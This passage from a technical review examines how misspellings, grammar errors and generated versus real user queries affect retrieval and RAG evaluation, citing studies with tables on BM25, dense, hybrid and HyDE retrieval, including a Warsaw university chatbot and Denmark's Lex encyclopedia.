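The error in "management" has little effect, and the correct entry stays in first place. The error in "epistaxis" removes the only word that distinguishes the entry on nosebleeds from the other entries on anticoagulants. The correct entry then ties with about 19 others and may not appear in the first ten results.

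Misspellings affect a dense retriever even though it doesn't match words directly, because its tokenizer cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary before the neural network processes it. The tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits other words into several pieces. *Revisiting Query Variation Robustness of Transformer Models* (Hagen, Scells and Potthast, 2024) gives the example of "weird", which the tokenizer of the language model BERT keeps whole, and the misspelling "wierd", which it splits into "wi", "er" and "d". These pieces occur in many unrelated words, so the network gets much less information about the intended word, and the query's vector changes.

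Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show why the move matters. Many dense retrievers score a document by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the query's, which is 1 when both point the same way. In this example, where all the angles are invented, the epistaxis entry points at 10° and an entry about stopping anticoagulants before surgery points at 60°.

| Query | Direction | Similarity to the epistaxis entry | Similarity to the surgery entry |
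|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20° | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Error in "management" | 23° | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Error in "epistaxis" | 45° | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The misspelled "epistaxis" adds little meaning, so "anticoagulants" pulls the query toward the surgery entry. A real retriever might do better if the pieces of the misspelled word still resembled those of the correct one.

Experiments have found that errors in rare words harm retrieval more than errors in common words. Hagen and colleagues cite work by Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas that found this for dense retrievers and identified BERT's tokenizer as part of the cause. In an extreme case from Penha and colleagues, changing "what is theraderm used for" to "what is thrraderm used for" reduced nDCG@10 by 100%, because no other word in the query identifies the product.

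An error probably does more harm in a short query, because fewer other words are left to match. Penha and colleagues put one error into each query of two collections. BM25's nDCG@10 fell by 43% to 52% on the collection whose queries averaged 5.5 words, and by 29% to 32% on the one whose queries averaged 10.5. The collections differ in other ways too, so length is only a likely explanation.

### Ways of producing errors

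Every method of adding errors to a test depends on an assumption about how people make them.

| Method | What the program does | Assumption about real mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Random edits | Swaps two neighbouring letters or replaces one with any other | Every letter is equally likely to go wrong |
| Keyboard neighbours | Replaces a letter with one from a nearby key | People know the spelling but miss the key |
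| Lookalikes | Replaces a letter with one of similar shape | Software misreads handwriting or a scan |
| Misspelling dictionary | Replaces a word with a recorded misspelling | People misspell only the words on the list |
| Prompt | Asks a language model to write with mistakes | The model's idea of careless typing matches people's |
| Personal history | Copies error patterns from someone's past writing | People make the same mistakes in a search box as elsewhere |

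A misspelling dictionary can make a test too easy, because it probably omits the product names and technical terms whose misspelling harms retrieval most. Random edits can misspell those words, but they also produce errors that few people would make.

Prompting a model to add errors gives the developer less control over how many appear and where. Jang and colleagues prompted a model to add grammar mistakes to questions, then used a grammar checker to confirm that each question contained at least one. That check can't show whether a person would have made the mistake.

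Human-written test queries are not always a better source of typing errors than model-written ones. The spelling in the UQV100 queries had been corrected, so Penha and colleagues had to add misspelling to their list of query variations themselves.

Liang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PersonalQuery-Benchmark*, used the past errors of individual people. They ran Amazon reviews through an automatic corrector and recorded what it changed, which gave about 30 errors per reviewer. They then built a profile of how often each reviewer made each type of error in each grammatical setting. If six of a reviewer's ten errors in adjectives before a noun were swapped letters, the profile gives swaps a 60% probability in that setting.

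Their program misspells a query by changing up to three words. It first tries to repeat a change the reviewer has made before. If none fits, it draws an error type from the reviewer's overall record.

Human judges who saw a reviewer's past errors rated 84.6% of the new errors as clearly consistent with them. In a harder test, Liang and colleagues tried to identify reviewers from errors drawn from their profiles. The correct reviewer came first in 9.35% of trials, compared with 6.47% when the errors came from another reviewer's profile and 5.76% when they came from the overall pattern. Individual habits are therefore detectable but faint, so a test set could probably use the average pattern of many people instead. Reviews may also be a poor guide to how people type in search boxes, where they use fewer words and may take less care.

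None of these methods covers speech. *SQuTR* (Li, 2026) turned 37,317 written queries into synthetic speech, added background noise, and found that retrieval got worse as the noise increased.

### How much retrieval suffers

In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) replaced letters with their keyboard neighbours in 10% or 25% of a question's words, leaving very common words unchanged. They made five misspelled versions of each question at each percentage. The table shows recall in the first five results, the percentage of a question's relevant documents that appear there. BGE is a dense retriever.

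| Questions | Retriever | No errors | 10% of words | 25% of words | Share lost at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | BM25 | 35.9 | 25.9 | 17.1 | 52% |
| Natural Questions | BGE | 64.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 | 47% |
| HotpotQA | BM25 | 60.8 | 54.3 | 41.9 | 31% |
| HotpotQA | BGE | 71.8 | 62.9 | 47.8 | 34% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | BM25 | 45.2 | 35.9 | 29.9 | 34% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | BGE | 36.1 | 30.4 | 27.8 | 23% |

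Perçin and colleagues conclude that sparse retrieval withstands typing errors better than dense retrieval, but their figures clearly support this only for HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, BM25 lost fewer points than BGE but a larger share of its score. On the biomedical questions, BM25 lost more by both measures.

They also tested the language models that write the answers. Without documents, the models did much worse on misspelled questions, but they mostly recovered when given the correct documents, especially at the 10% level. Much of the harm to a RAG system therefore comes from failing to find the documents, not from misreading the question.

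Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *QE-RAG*, measured how errors in questions affect final answers. They corrupted either 20% or 40% of the questions in six datasets, using spelling, keyboard and lookalike errors in a ratio of 3:1:1. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. A standard RAG system's average score across the datasets and two language models fell from 41.8 with no corrupted questions to 38.0 with 20% corrupted and 34.4 with 40%.

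These drops look modest because most of the questions were still correct. If the correct questions kept their average of 41.8, the corrupted ones must have averaged about 23 in both versions, a little over half as much. The overall score therefore depends heavily on the share of corrupted questions, which the researchers chose. To predict accuracy in use, a developer would need to know the share of such questions in a real query log. Hagen and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 26% of queries contain typing errors, but it dates from 2003.

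### Accuracy and robustness

Liang and colleagues compared seven systems on searches for baby products, musical instruments and video games. They had a small language model write 3,654 correctly spelled queries, each containing five fixed terms for a product. They then used the reviewers' error profiles to create misspelled versions of 2,862 of these queries. The table gives Hit@10 for the queries with both versions, averaged over the three product areas.

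| System | How it ranks products | Correct | Misspelled | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Shared words | 34.6% | 24.6% | 29% |
| SPLADE | Shared words, with weights and related words from a neural network | 35.3% | 29.2% | 17% |
| GTE-base | One vector per text | 19.7% | 13.9% | 30% |
| ColBERTv2 | One vector per token | 20.2% | 13.9% | 31% |
| BGE-M3 | A mix of the three neural methods above | 33.2% | 28.6% | 14% |
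| Llama 3.1 8B | Reranks BM25's first 25 results | 37.2% | 27.5% | 26% |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | Reranks BM25's first 25 results | 37.7% | 28.6% | 24% |

The Qwen reranker was the most accurate system on correct queries, but SPLADE overtook it on misspelled ones. BM25 was slightly better than BGE-M3 on correct queries but four points worse on misspelled ones.

Whether this should change a developer's choice depends on how many queries contain errors. On these figures, the Qwen reranker would still outperform SPLADE overall unless more than about 80% of queries were misspelled. BGE-M3 would outperform BM25 once more than about 26% were misspelled.

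Liang and colleagues report losses in percentage points, which makes weak systems look more robust than they are. GTE-base lost 5.8 points and BM25 lost 10.1, but GTE-base had fewer hits to begin with, so each system lost about 30% of its hits.

The two rerankers could only reorder BM25's first 25 results. When a misspelled word kept the right product out of those results, neither reranker could recover it, so their losses are weak evidence of how well language models handle misspelled text.

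The benchmark also left out some of the most damaging errors. To keep the meaning constant, Liang and colleagues used another dense model to compare each misspelled query with the original, and rejected 1,980 pairs whose vectors were too far apart. But dense retrievers fail when a small typing error moves the query's vector a long way, so the true losses may be larger, particularly for dense systems.

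### Broken grammar

Grammar mistakes do less harm than spelling errors when the important words remain intact. Jang and colleagues tested both kinds of error on questions that require facts from several documents. A Llama model with dense retrieval answered 37.6% of the original questions correctly, 35.6% of those with grammar errors and 23.0% of those with spelling errors.

One of the ungrammatical questions reads "Who are the childs of the director from film Mukhyamantri 1996?" The film's title, the year and the word "director" are intact. The misspelled version begins "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme" and has errors in five of its twelve words. Some of the difference between 35.6% and 23.0% may therefore come from the number of errors, not just their type.

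Errors can also make an adaptive RAG system skip a search that the model needs. Spelling errors produced some of the highest rates of this failure, at up to 9.4% of questions.

The larger losses that Cao and colleagues found with translated questions may be partly due to damaged names.

Word order alone matters very little. In the study by Penha and colleagues, swapping two words at random left BM25's scores unchanged, since BM25 ignores order. On one collection, the average change across seven ranking methods was below 0.01.

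Small connecting words can matter more. Liang and colleagues compared pairs of correctly spelled queries that used the same five product terms in differently built sentences. When at least one query in a pair found the product in BM25's first ten results, the other missed it 28% of the time, compared with 12% for SPLADE. Since BM25 ignores word order, its differences must come from the words around the product terms, such as "I am looking for", which some product descriptions also contain. They chose pairs of users whose sentence patterns differed greatly, so ordinary pairs would probably agree more often.

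### Training retrievers to expect errors

In 2022, Penha and colleagues found that misspelling words in a question hurt retrieval more than reordering its words, paraphrasing it or reducing it to keywords. One misspelled word per query lowered nDCG@10 by an average of 0.25 across seven ranking methods on a collection of web questions. The best method, a reranker built on the language model T5, fell from 0.70 to between 0.40 and 0.50.

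One remedy is to train a retriever on pairs of correct and misspelled queries until it ranks documents similarly for both. Another is to replace the tokenizer with one that builds each word's representation from its letters, so that "wierd" and "weird" have similar representations. The retriever CharacterBERT-DR-ST uses both methods.

Hagen and colleagues tested it in 2024 alongside newer models. Every model reranked documents that BM25 had found with the original query, so the scores reflect only how the model itself handled the changed wording. These are the nDCG@10 scores on ANTIQUE, a collection of open-ended questions.

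| Model | Original | Misspelled | Common words removed | Cut to a short title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.25 | 0.18–0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| CharacterBERT-DR-ST | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| E5-Mistral | 0.41 | 0.37–0.38 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Ada v2 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

CharacterBERT-DR-ST, a model trained on typing errors, lost less ranking quality from misspelling than SBERT, an ordinary BERT-based model. But it lost more than SBERT when the researchers removed common words such as "what" and "is", so its training had not made it robust to other changes. E5-Mistral, a much larger model with no special training for typing errors, lost about as little from misspelling as CharacterBERT-DR-ST and ranked documents far better.

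Three of these models handled keyword queries worse than misspelled ones. Hagen and colleagues suggest that neural models use common words to work out a sentence's context. They cite an estimate that about 70% of information-seeking web searches are keyword queries, so a test that adds typing errors to full questions may miss a more common problem.

They then trained CharacterBERT-DR-ST and E5-Mistral on misspelled, reordered and shortened queries together. The vectors of the altered queries moved closer to those of the originals, but the average ranking scores hardly changed. CharacterBERT-DR-ST's score on the original queries fell from 0.29 to 0.27.

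Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* that retrievers built from large language models withstood misspellings better than older BERT-style retrievers, but replacing words with synonyms still caused trouble across model families. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models tended to be more robust. A developer with a recent retriever may therefore learn more from testing synonyms than from adding more typing errors.

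Training on errors can still help a small retriever. Zhang and colleagues trained one by pulling the vector of each misspelled question toward a relevant document and pushing it away from other documents. With 20% of questions corrupted, the RAG system's average F1 rose from 38.0 to 39.1. It also rose slightly on correct questions, from 41.8 to 42.3. The same software produced the errors for training and testing, so the gain on human errors could be smaller.

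### When the system corrects spelling first

Most of these tests send the misspelled query straight to the retriever. In deployment, a phone keyboard may fix the error before the user presses search, or the system may correct it before searching, as chATLAS does in assistant mode.

Correcting questions before the search can make results worse. When Zhang and colleagues had language models correct every question, average F1 fell from 41.8 to 27.9 on questions that had no errors. With 20% of questions corrupted, F1 was 26.9 with correction and 38.0 without it. The researchers attribute the drop to overcorrection, in which a model replaces unusual wording with something more common. They used 2024 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and newer ones would probably do better.

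A corrector trained for the task worked much better. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 examples to restore the original question using retrieved documents. Together with the retriever trained on errors, it raised average F1 to 40.2 with 20% of questions corrupted, and it did not harm questions that were already correct.

General spell checkers do worst on specialist collections. Perçin and colleagues note that existing checkers often flag "agentic", a recent term in AI, as a mistake. The rare words that BM25 depends on most are the least likely to be in a spell checker's dictionary. If the checker changes a correctly typed product name, the user gets the same bad results as if they had mistyped it.

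Suppose 15% of queries contain errors, and a retriever finds the right document for 80% of correct queries and 50% of misspelled ones. Its overall Hit@10 is 75.5%. A corrector repairs 80% of the misspelled queries but also damages some correct ones, lowering the retriever's success rate on those to 50%.

| Correct queries that the corrector damages | Overall Hit@10 |
|---|---|
| None | 79.1% |
| 2% | 78.6% |
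| 10% | 76.6% |
| 20% | 74.0% |

The corrector stops being worthwhile when it damages about 14% of correct queries. A test made up only of misspelled queries would show the repairs but none of this damage. Developers can measure both by running each query through the whole system in both its correct and misspelled forms, and by including plenty of correctly typed names and technical terms. Running the same queries through the retriever alone then shows whether a failure comes from the corrector or from the search.

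## Generated and real queries compared on the same system

Unlike the studies of style and typing errors, which changed queries on purpose, two studies from 2026 each ran generated queries and people's own queries through the same retrieval system. One was at a university in Warsaw and the other at Denmark's national encyclopedia. In both, tests on generated queries favored a different design than tests on real ones. Some of the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest, and the kinds of queries that benefited from word matching differed between the two systems.

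### A university chatbot in Warsaw

MiNIonek is a chatbot that answers students' questions about timetables, scholarships, courses and paperwork at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. It searches the faculty's official web pages and PDF documents. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) tested the chatbot's retrieval before launch with two sets of questions.

With its default settings, Google's Gemini Notebook, formerly NotebookLM, generated the 1,851 questions in the first set from 165 pages and documents. The second set came from a survey in which students gave queries about their studies that they had recently needed answered. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 322 queries from 89 students.

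Two annotators, both students at the faculty who had assembled the document collection, then looked for the page that answered each student query. They found one for 165 queries, by coincidence also the number of sources behind the generated questions. The other 157 queries depended on personal circumstances or live data, or were too ambiguous to match to one document.

| | Generated questions | Student queries |
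|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Most common topic | Syllabi and electives (19.1%) | Class schedule (27.0%) |
| Different source pages | 165 | 53 |
| Share for the most requested page | 5.5% | 25.3% |
| Share for the three most requested pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| No single source page | 0% | 49% |

One generated question reads "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" A student wrote "Session end date?"

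The generated and student queries differ in topic as much as in wording. Class schedules made up 27.0% of the student queries but 8.3% of the generated ones. Gemini Notebook wrote about internships more than four times as often as students asked about them, and about theses five times as often. It wrote no questions in the academic calendar category, though the calendar page answered a quarter of the student queries that had a source page. Generating more questions would not have helped much, because a random sample of 165 already covered 93% of the topics in the full set, and further questions mostly added more pages on the same topics.

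### How far the scores fell

All three retrieval set-ups used the same model, BGE-M3, to turn text into vectors. Two used dense retrieval with different databases, and the third added BM25. The student scores cover only the 165 queries with a source page.

| Set-up | Hit@5, generated | Hit@5, students | Student queries with a hit | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ChromaDB | 0.820 | 0.527 | 87 | 0.33 |
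| Dense, Qdrant | 0.849 | 0.545 | 90 | 1.57 |
| Hybrid, Qdrant | 0.896 | 0.527 | 87 | 2.70 |

The drop of 29 to 37 points is too large for sample size to explain. When Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions, the hybrid set-up never scored below 0.824. Their confidence intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, but wider ones would still leave a big gap. They calculated the intervals as if the queries were independent, even though each student supplied between three and four on average.

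The cause of the drop is less certain, because student queries were shorter and also asked about different pages. Kucia and Gawlik compared the two sets within each topic and found that student queries still did worse in six of the seven largest shared topics, so the mix of topics cannot be the whole explanation. But a topic can include many pages. About 42 of the 165 student queries had the academic calendar as their answer, so if the retriever handled that page badly, it could account for more than half of the 75 to 78 misses. The Warsaw study did not test shortened versions of the generated questions with the same source pages, which would have isolated the effect of length.

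Some misses may also be false, because each query had only one page marked as correct. One annotator chose that page, although the two annotators discussed queries that touched on more than one procedure.

### A score that a fixed list can match

Kucia and Gawlik calculated that always returning the five most requested pages, whatever the question, would score 0.545 on the student queries, the same as their best retriever. On the generated questions, this method scores only 0.233.

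The shares of the most requested pages allow the same comparison for shorter lists.

| Results counted | Always the most requested pages | Dense, Qdrant | Hybrid, Qdrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.321 |
| First three | 0.444 | 0.497 | 0.461 |
| First five | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.527 |

The retrievers did better than the fixed list at putting the right page first, but their advantage shrank as the list grew. The comparison favors the fixed list unfairly, since choosing it requires knowing which pages students ask for most. The fixed list also can't help students who need one of the other 48 pages, some of which a retriever can find. But five links on the chatbot's opening screen would have led as many of these students to the right page as the search did. A Hit@5 of 0.545 is therefore little evidence of how good the retriever is without a comparison to such a list.

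The score also leaves out the 157 queries without a source page. Only 47% of the queries about class schedules and 30% of those about syllabi and electives had one, and these were the two topics students asked about most. The best set-up returned the right page for 28% of all 322 queries. That figure understates how well retrieval worked, because no page could have answered many of the others. An ambiguous query needs a follow-up question, and a query about a student's own situation may need a member of staff. The generated questions did not test how the system handles either kind of query.

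### A reversal of three queries

Kucia and Gawlik claim that the generated questions pointed to the wrong retriever. Hybrid retrieval scored highest on those questions, but on the student queries it scored 0.527, lower than the 0.545 for dense retrieval in the same database. They conclude that BM25 helps with long questions but not short ones.

That difference is 87 hits against 90. Even if only three queries changed, all from hit to miss, that is weak evidence, because three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. If other queries changed in both directions, the evidence is weaker still. Which method scores higher also depends on how many results count, since hybrid retrieval put the right page first for 53 queries and dense retrieval for 52.

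The two dense set-ups also differ by three hits, although they use the same model and neither uses BM25. Changing the database therefore moved the student score as much as adding word matching did. The hybrid set-up and the ChromaDB set-up have identical student scores on all five measures in the paper. Two different methods are unlikely to match so exactly by chance, so the hybrid figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

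On the generated questions, hybrid retrieval found about 87 more source pages than dense retrieval in the same database, so its advantage there is probably real. It showed no similar benefit on the student queries, but there are too few of them to rule out a small one.

In the paper's headline comparison, hybrid retrieval took eight times as long as the fastest set-up, but most of that difference came from the change of database. Within Qdrant, adding BM25 increased the time per query from 1.57 to 2.70 seconds.

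The student queries came from a survey, not from people using the chatbot. Students listed several queries, and Kucia and Gawlik acknowledge that tiredness with the form may have made them write less than they would to an assistant.

### The Danish national encyclopedia

*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) uses a larger set of real queries, taken from logs. It studies the RAG system at Lex, Denmark's national encyclopedia, which answers questions from about 240,000 articles. The study compares 1,000 logged queries with three sets of 1,000 generated queries each.

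All three generated sets began with the same encyclopedia articles. GPT-5.2 received an article, a writing style and some real queries as examples, and wrote a question the article could answer. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then rewrote each question twice, once as a keyword query of 5 to 10 words and once as a natural question.

| | Logged | Generated, original | Generated, keywords | Generated, conversational |
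|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| One word only | 8.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 16 words or more | 6.6% | 67.7% | 0.5% | 39.4% |
| Contains a question mark | 29.8% | 85.5% | 10.6% | 98.7% |

GPT-5.2 wrote questions three times as long as the logged queries, even with real examples in the prompt. The keyword rewrites nearly matched the logged queries in average length but varied much less. The logged queries ranged from single words to full sentences, and 40% were in keyword style, compared with almost 95% of the rewrites.

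The researchers tested five retrieval methods. Two of them, query expansion and HyDE, call a language model before searching. Query expansion adds related terms to the query, and HyDE searches with a hypothetical article that the model writes. If a search returns no documents, the system declines to answer. The researchers call the share of queries with at least one returned document "coverage". The table gives the results for the logged queries.

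| Method | Coverage | Sources graded 4 or 5 out of 5 | Time including the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 62.6% | 48.5% | 33 s |
| Dense with a reranker | 62.8% | Not reported | 33 s |
| Hybrid | 72.2% | 56.9% | 37 s |
| Query expansion | 77.9% | 63.3% | 60 s |
| HyDE | 86.4% | 72.5% | 96 s |

A query can count as covered even if the returned document is wrong. The logged queries had no labels identifying which articles answered them, so a language model graded the relevance of the returned sources. For about 15% of all logged queries, hybrid retrieval returned sources, but the model graded them below 4.

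A search for the nearest vectors normally returns something, however distant. The system presumably discards results below some similarity threshold, so coverage would depend partly on where its developers set that threshold. An imagined article may pass it more easily than a two-word query simply because it reads more like the real articles.

Hussain and Nielbo describe the source of the logged queries as production search logs, but only a closed panel of users had access to the chatbot before its public launch, planned for October, according to the Center for Humanities Computing's *Lex chatbot beta to be launched this October* (2026). The queries may have come from this selected group, or from the encyclopedia's ordinary search box, in which case people wrote them for a different tool.

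### Matching the length was not enough

HyDE's coverage was 14.2 points higher than that of hybrid retrieval on the logged queries and 32.9 points higher on the generated keyword queries. A developer who used the keyword set would therefore have greatly overestimated the benefit of HyDE, even though the set's queries had almost the right average length.

The paper does not list every coverage figure for the generated sets, but its ranges and differences are enough to work out most of them to within about a point.

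| Queries | Average words | Dense | Hybrid | HyDE | HyDE's lead over hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | 7.0 | 62.6% | 72.2% | 86.4% | 14.2 points |
| Generated, keywords | 6.5 | 57% | 62% | 95% | 32.9 points |
| Generated, conversational | 14.4 | 79% | 79% | 94% | About 14 points |

The conversational questions were twice as long as the logged queries, but HyDE's lead was about the same on both. That may be partly luck, because dense, hybrid and HyDE retrieval all had higher coverage on the conversational questions. A test using only those questions would have given a good estimate of HyDE's lead but a poor estimate of coverage on the logged queries.

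Hussain and Nielbo attribute the gap between generated and real queries to the generated queries' greater length and broader vocabulary, which reduce their overlap with the articles. Vocabulary might explain the result for the keyword queries, but length can't. The logged query "Menneskets anatomi" ("human anatomy") names a topic. The keyword query "impressionisme fransk maleri 1800-tal stil" ("impressionism French painting 19th-century style") has several extra terms because GPT-3.5 Turbo made it from a question about how impressionism differed from earlier styles, and it keeps the content of that question.

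Hybrid retrieval's coverage was about 10 points higher on the logged queries than on the keyword queries, which explains only about half of the difference between 32.9 and 14.2 points. The rest comes from HyDE, whose coverage was about 9 points lower on the logged queries. That drop may have little to do with wording. Every generated query came from an article in the encyclopedia, whereas people can ask about subjects it does not cover, so HyDE had less room to improve results on the logged queries.

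### How many queries need a language model

In the paper's best-known figures, generated queries suggest a need for LLM augmentation (query expansion or HyDE) in over 90% of cases, but only 27.8% of real queries need it. The two figures cannot be based on the same criterion.

The 27.8% is the share of logged queries for which hybrid retrieval returned nothing. The same share for the generated sets is between about 21% and 38%, far below the paper's "over 90%". The paper never defines that figure, but it appears next to a statement that methods using a language model reached 93% to 95% coverage on generated queries, so it is probably the share for which HyDE returned something. Hybrid retrieval had already returned something for most of those queries, so most of them did not need HyDE by the criterion used for the 27.8%.

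The paper also has data for a fairer comparison. For each query, Hussain and Nielbo identified the cheapest method that produced the best-scoring answer. They kept the queries where the best and worst methods' scores differed by at least 1.5 points on a five-point scale.

| Criterion | Logged | Generated, original | Generated, keywords | Generated, conversational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid retrieval returned nothing | 27.8% | Between 21% and 38% | About 38% | About 21% |
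| Best method used a language model, among queries with a large difference | 52.4% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 63.3% |
| The same queries as a share of all 1,000 | 31.9% | 42.5% | 45.1% | 26.9% |

The last row is the second row multiplied by the number of queries with a large difference. By this measure, the original and keyword sets overstated the need for a language model by 11 to 13 points, while the conversational set understated it by 5. Estimates from generated queries can therefore be too high or too low, though by much less than the headline figures suggest.

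An error of this size was still enough to change a design decision. Hussain and Nielbo built a cascade that tries hybrid retrieval first, then query expansion if that returns nothing, and HyDE as a last resort. They compared it with using HyDE for every query. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and queries that retrieved no documents got 1.

| Queries | HyDE every time | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
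| Logged | 3.944 | 4.084 |
| Generated, original | 4.607 | 4.559 |
| Generated, keywords | 4.610 | 4.471 |
| Generated, conversational | 4.610 | 4.620 |

A team that tested only on the keyword queries would have chosen HyDE for everything. On the logged queries, HyDE gave worse answers and took an average of 96 seconds instead of 66. Unlike the reversal in Warsaw, this one was measured on 1,000 queries in each set, and the difference on the logged queries was statistically significant. However, any query without a document gets the lowest possible score, so coverage is important to the results.

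HyDE's weakness on logged queries is partly unexplained. Hybrid retrieval returned results for 722 queries. It scored higher than HyDE on 21.2% of them, by an average of 2.0 points, and lower on 19.3%, by an average of 1.3 points. Hussain and Nielbo suggest that the hypothetical article HyDE generates draws the search toward related but less relevant subjects. But on the 500 logged queries that all five methods answered, HyDE's sources got slightly higher grades than those from hybrid retrieval (4.73 against 4.61). The queries on which HyDE scored much lower may therefore be mainly those for which it returned nothing.

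### Why word matching helped different queries

Adding BM25 to dense retrieval had nearly opposite effects in the two cases.

| System and measure | Queries | Change from dense to hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw, right page in the first five | Generated | +4.7 points |
| Warsaw, right page in the first five | Students | −1.8 points (three queries) |
| Denmark, any document returned | Generated, keywords | About +5 points |
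| Denmark, any document returned | Generated, conversational | About +1 point |
| Denmark, any document returned | Logged | +9.6 points |

In Warsaw, only the generated questions clearly benefited, while in Denmark the logged queries benefited most. Kucia and Gawlik argue that BM25 favours long questions because they contain more keywords, but this does not explain the Danish results, where conversational questions about as long as the generated ones in Warsaw gained almost nothing.

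Part of the contrast comes from the measures. Adding a second list of results can only increase the chance that a system returns something, so hybrid retrieval could hardly have scored lower on coverage. It can score lower on Hit@5, because merging the lists can push a relevant page out of the top five. With reciprocal rank fusion, a page that dense retrieval ranks third and BM25 does not return scores 1/63, or 0.016. A page that both methods rank tenth scores 2/70, or 0.029, and so ranks higher. In a test on 1,000 questions in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), adding BM25 in this way lowered Hit@5 from 16.3% to 14.9%.

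In Denmark, hybrid retrieval still beat dense retrieval by 8.4 points on the logged queries when only sources graded 4 or 5 were counted, so the benefit did not come only from returning more documents. BM25 must have been finding relevant articles that dense retrieval missed.

BM25 probably benefits from the way an encyclopedia is organised. Each subject usually has one main article with the subject as its title, and many users type that name. The name is rare in the collection and prominent in the right article. A student who types "Session end date?" is looking for a fact in an academic calendar, and many other university pages may also mention sessions and dates.

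One result from Warsaw fits this explanation. Student queries did better than generated ones on only one of the seven large topics, class schedules. Kucia and Gawlik attribute this to the students' broad keywords, which match the main schedule page, and to the generated questions being too complicated. The students were in effect typing the name of a page, as the encyclopedia's users do. The researchers did not report how much BM25 contributed to those hits, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

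The generated queries also differed between the two studies. Gemini Notebook's questions may have kept more wording from the faculty's pages, which would give BM25 more to match. In the Danish study, a second model rewrote each question, with instructions to avoid abstract compound nouns in the conversational version. That step could easily have removed a title or technical term. Neither paper reports how many words the queries shared with their source pages, which would be the most direct check.

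*Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026) reports a result in the same direction as Warsaw's on a third system. Hybrid retrieval did best on 50 expert-written queries, while SPLADE, a sparse method, did best on 200 generated ones. The paper attributes this to the generated queries being more like keywords, which is the opposite of the explanation in Warsaw. But the expert queries had graded judgments for many papers, whereas for each generated query, only the source document counted as correct. The different labels, as well as the different queries, could therefore explain why the best method changed.

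Other evidence suggests that no simple rule about queries will predict when BM25 helps. *The Fusion Tax* (2026) tested how well 17 features of a query predicted that hybrid retrieval would do worse than it should. Query length contributed little to the predictions on any of the seven collections, and the useful features varied between collections. A first result from dense retrieval that clearly stood out from the rest was a good sign on some collections but a bad one on TREC-COVID, where BM25 was as strong as dense retrieval.

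Hussain and Nielbo got a similar result when they trained models to predict from a query's text which retrieval method would suit it. Their best classifier sent over 90% of 5,000 new logged queries to HyDE, including most of those with one to three words. They conclude that the right method depends on what the index contains, which can be found out only by searching it. The effect of BM25 in Warsaw is therefore poor evidence of its effect in an encyclopedia, whether the queries are real or generated.

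### Real queries that are not short

The student and encyclopedia queries both averaged about seven words, but asking for shorter synthetic queries would be wrong for some systems, judging by logs from Asta, an AI research assistant. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) compared two Asta tools with Semantic Scholar, a traditional academic search engine. The tools were PaperFinder, which returns a list of papers, and ScholarQA, which writes a report with citations.

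| | PaperFinder | ScholarQA | Semantic Scholar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 17.0 | 37.0 | 5.4 |
| Average number of constraints | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.15 |

A constraint is a condition such as a publication date or a research method. The researchers published 258,935 queries that users sent to the two Asta tools from February to August 2025. Ai2, the institute behind Asta, says in its summary *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026) that all of these users agreed to share their data.

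PaperFinder's average is close to the 15.7 words of the generated questions in Warsaw, but the queries behind these averages are very different. Keyword queries were still the most common kind on both Asta tools, and a minority of very long queries raised the average. For example, nine five-word queries and one pasted 300-word passage would average 34.5 words, although none of the ten is close to that length. A generator that always writes 17-word questions would match PaperFinder's average but produce neither keyword queries nor pasted passages.

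The long queries also contain material that rarely appears in a question generated from one document. Some users pasted paragraphs from their own drafts and asked for supporting references. One asked PaperFinder to "fill this tabel with 10 jurnal bellow", and others tried to find a paper from a single claim they remembered. Some users wanted writing instead of search, such as a draft of a thesis section.

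Longer queries did not necessarily use more of the documents' vocabulary. Haddad and colleagues give the example of "BERT fine-tuning instability" rewritten as "why some language models behave unpredictably when trained further". The second version has three times as many words but loses the rare term that BM25 would match best. A language model classified 66% of PaperFinder queries as containing at least one abstract concept of this kind, compared with 38% on Semantic Scholar. Part of that difference may reflect length, since a longer query is more likely to contain one.

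People may choose Asta for more complicated tasks and Semantic Scholar for finding a known paper, so the comparison does not show that the same person writes more when given an AI tool. The analysis also covers only the first query in each PaperFinder conversation, and follow-up queries could be shorter. Queries on the traditional search engine are getting longer too, from an average of 4.8 words in 2022 to more than 6 in 2025.

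The seven-word averages from Warsaw and Denmark may therefore reflect where people wrote their queries as much as what they wanted to know. The Warsaw students filled in a survey, and many of the Danish queries look as if they were typed into an encyclopedia's search box. If students write to MiNIonek as some researchers write to Asta, its real queries will be longer than the survey's, and some may include a pasted email or a description of the student's situation. Neither the survey nor Gemini Notebook's questions would have tested the chatbot on such queries.

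## Whether generated queries rank retrieval systems correctly

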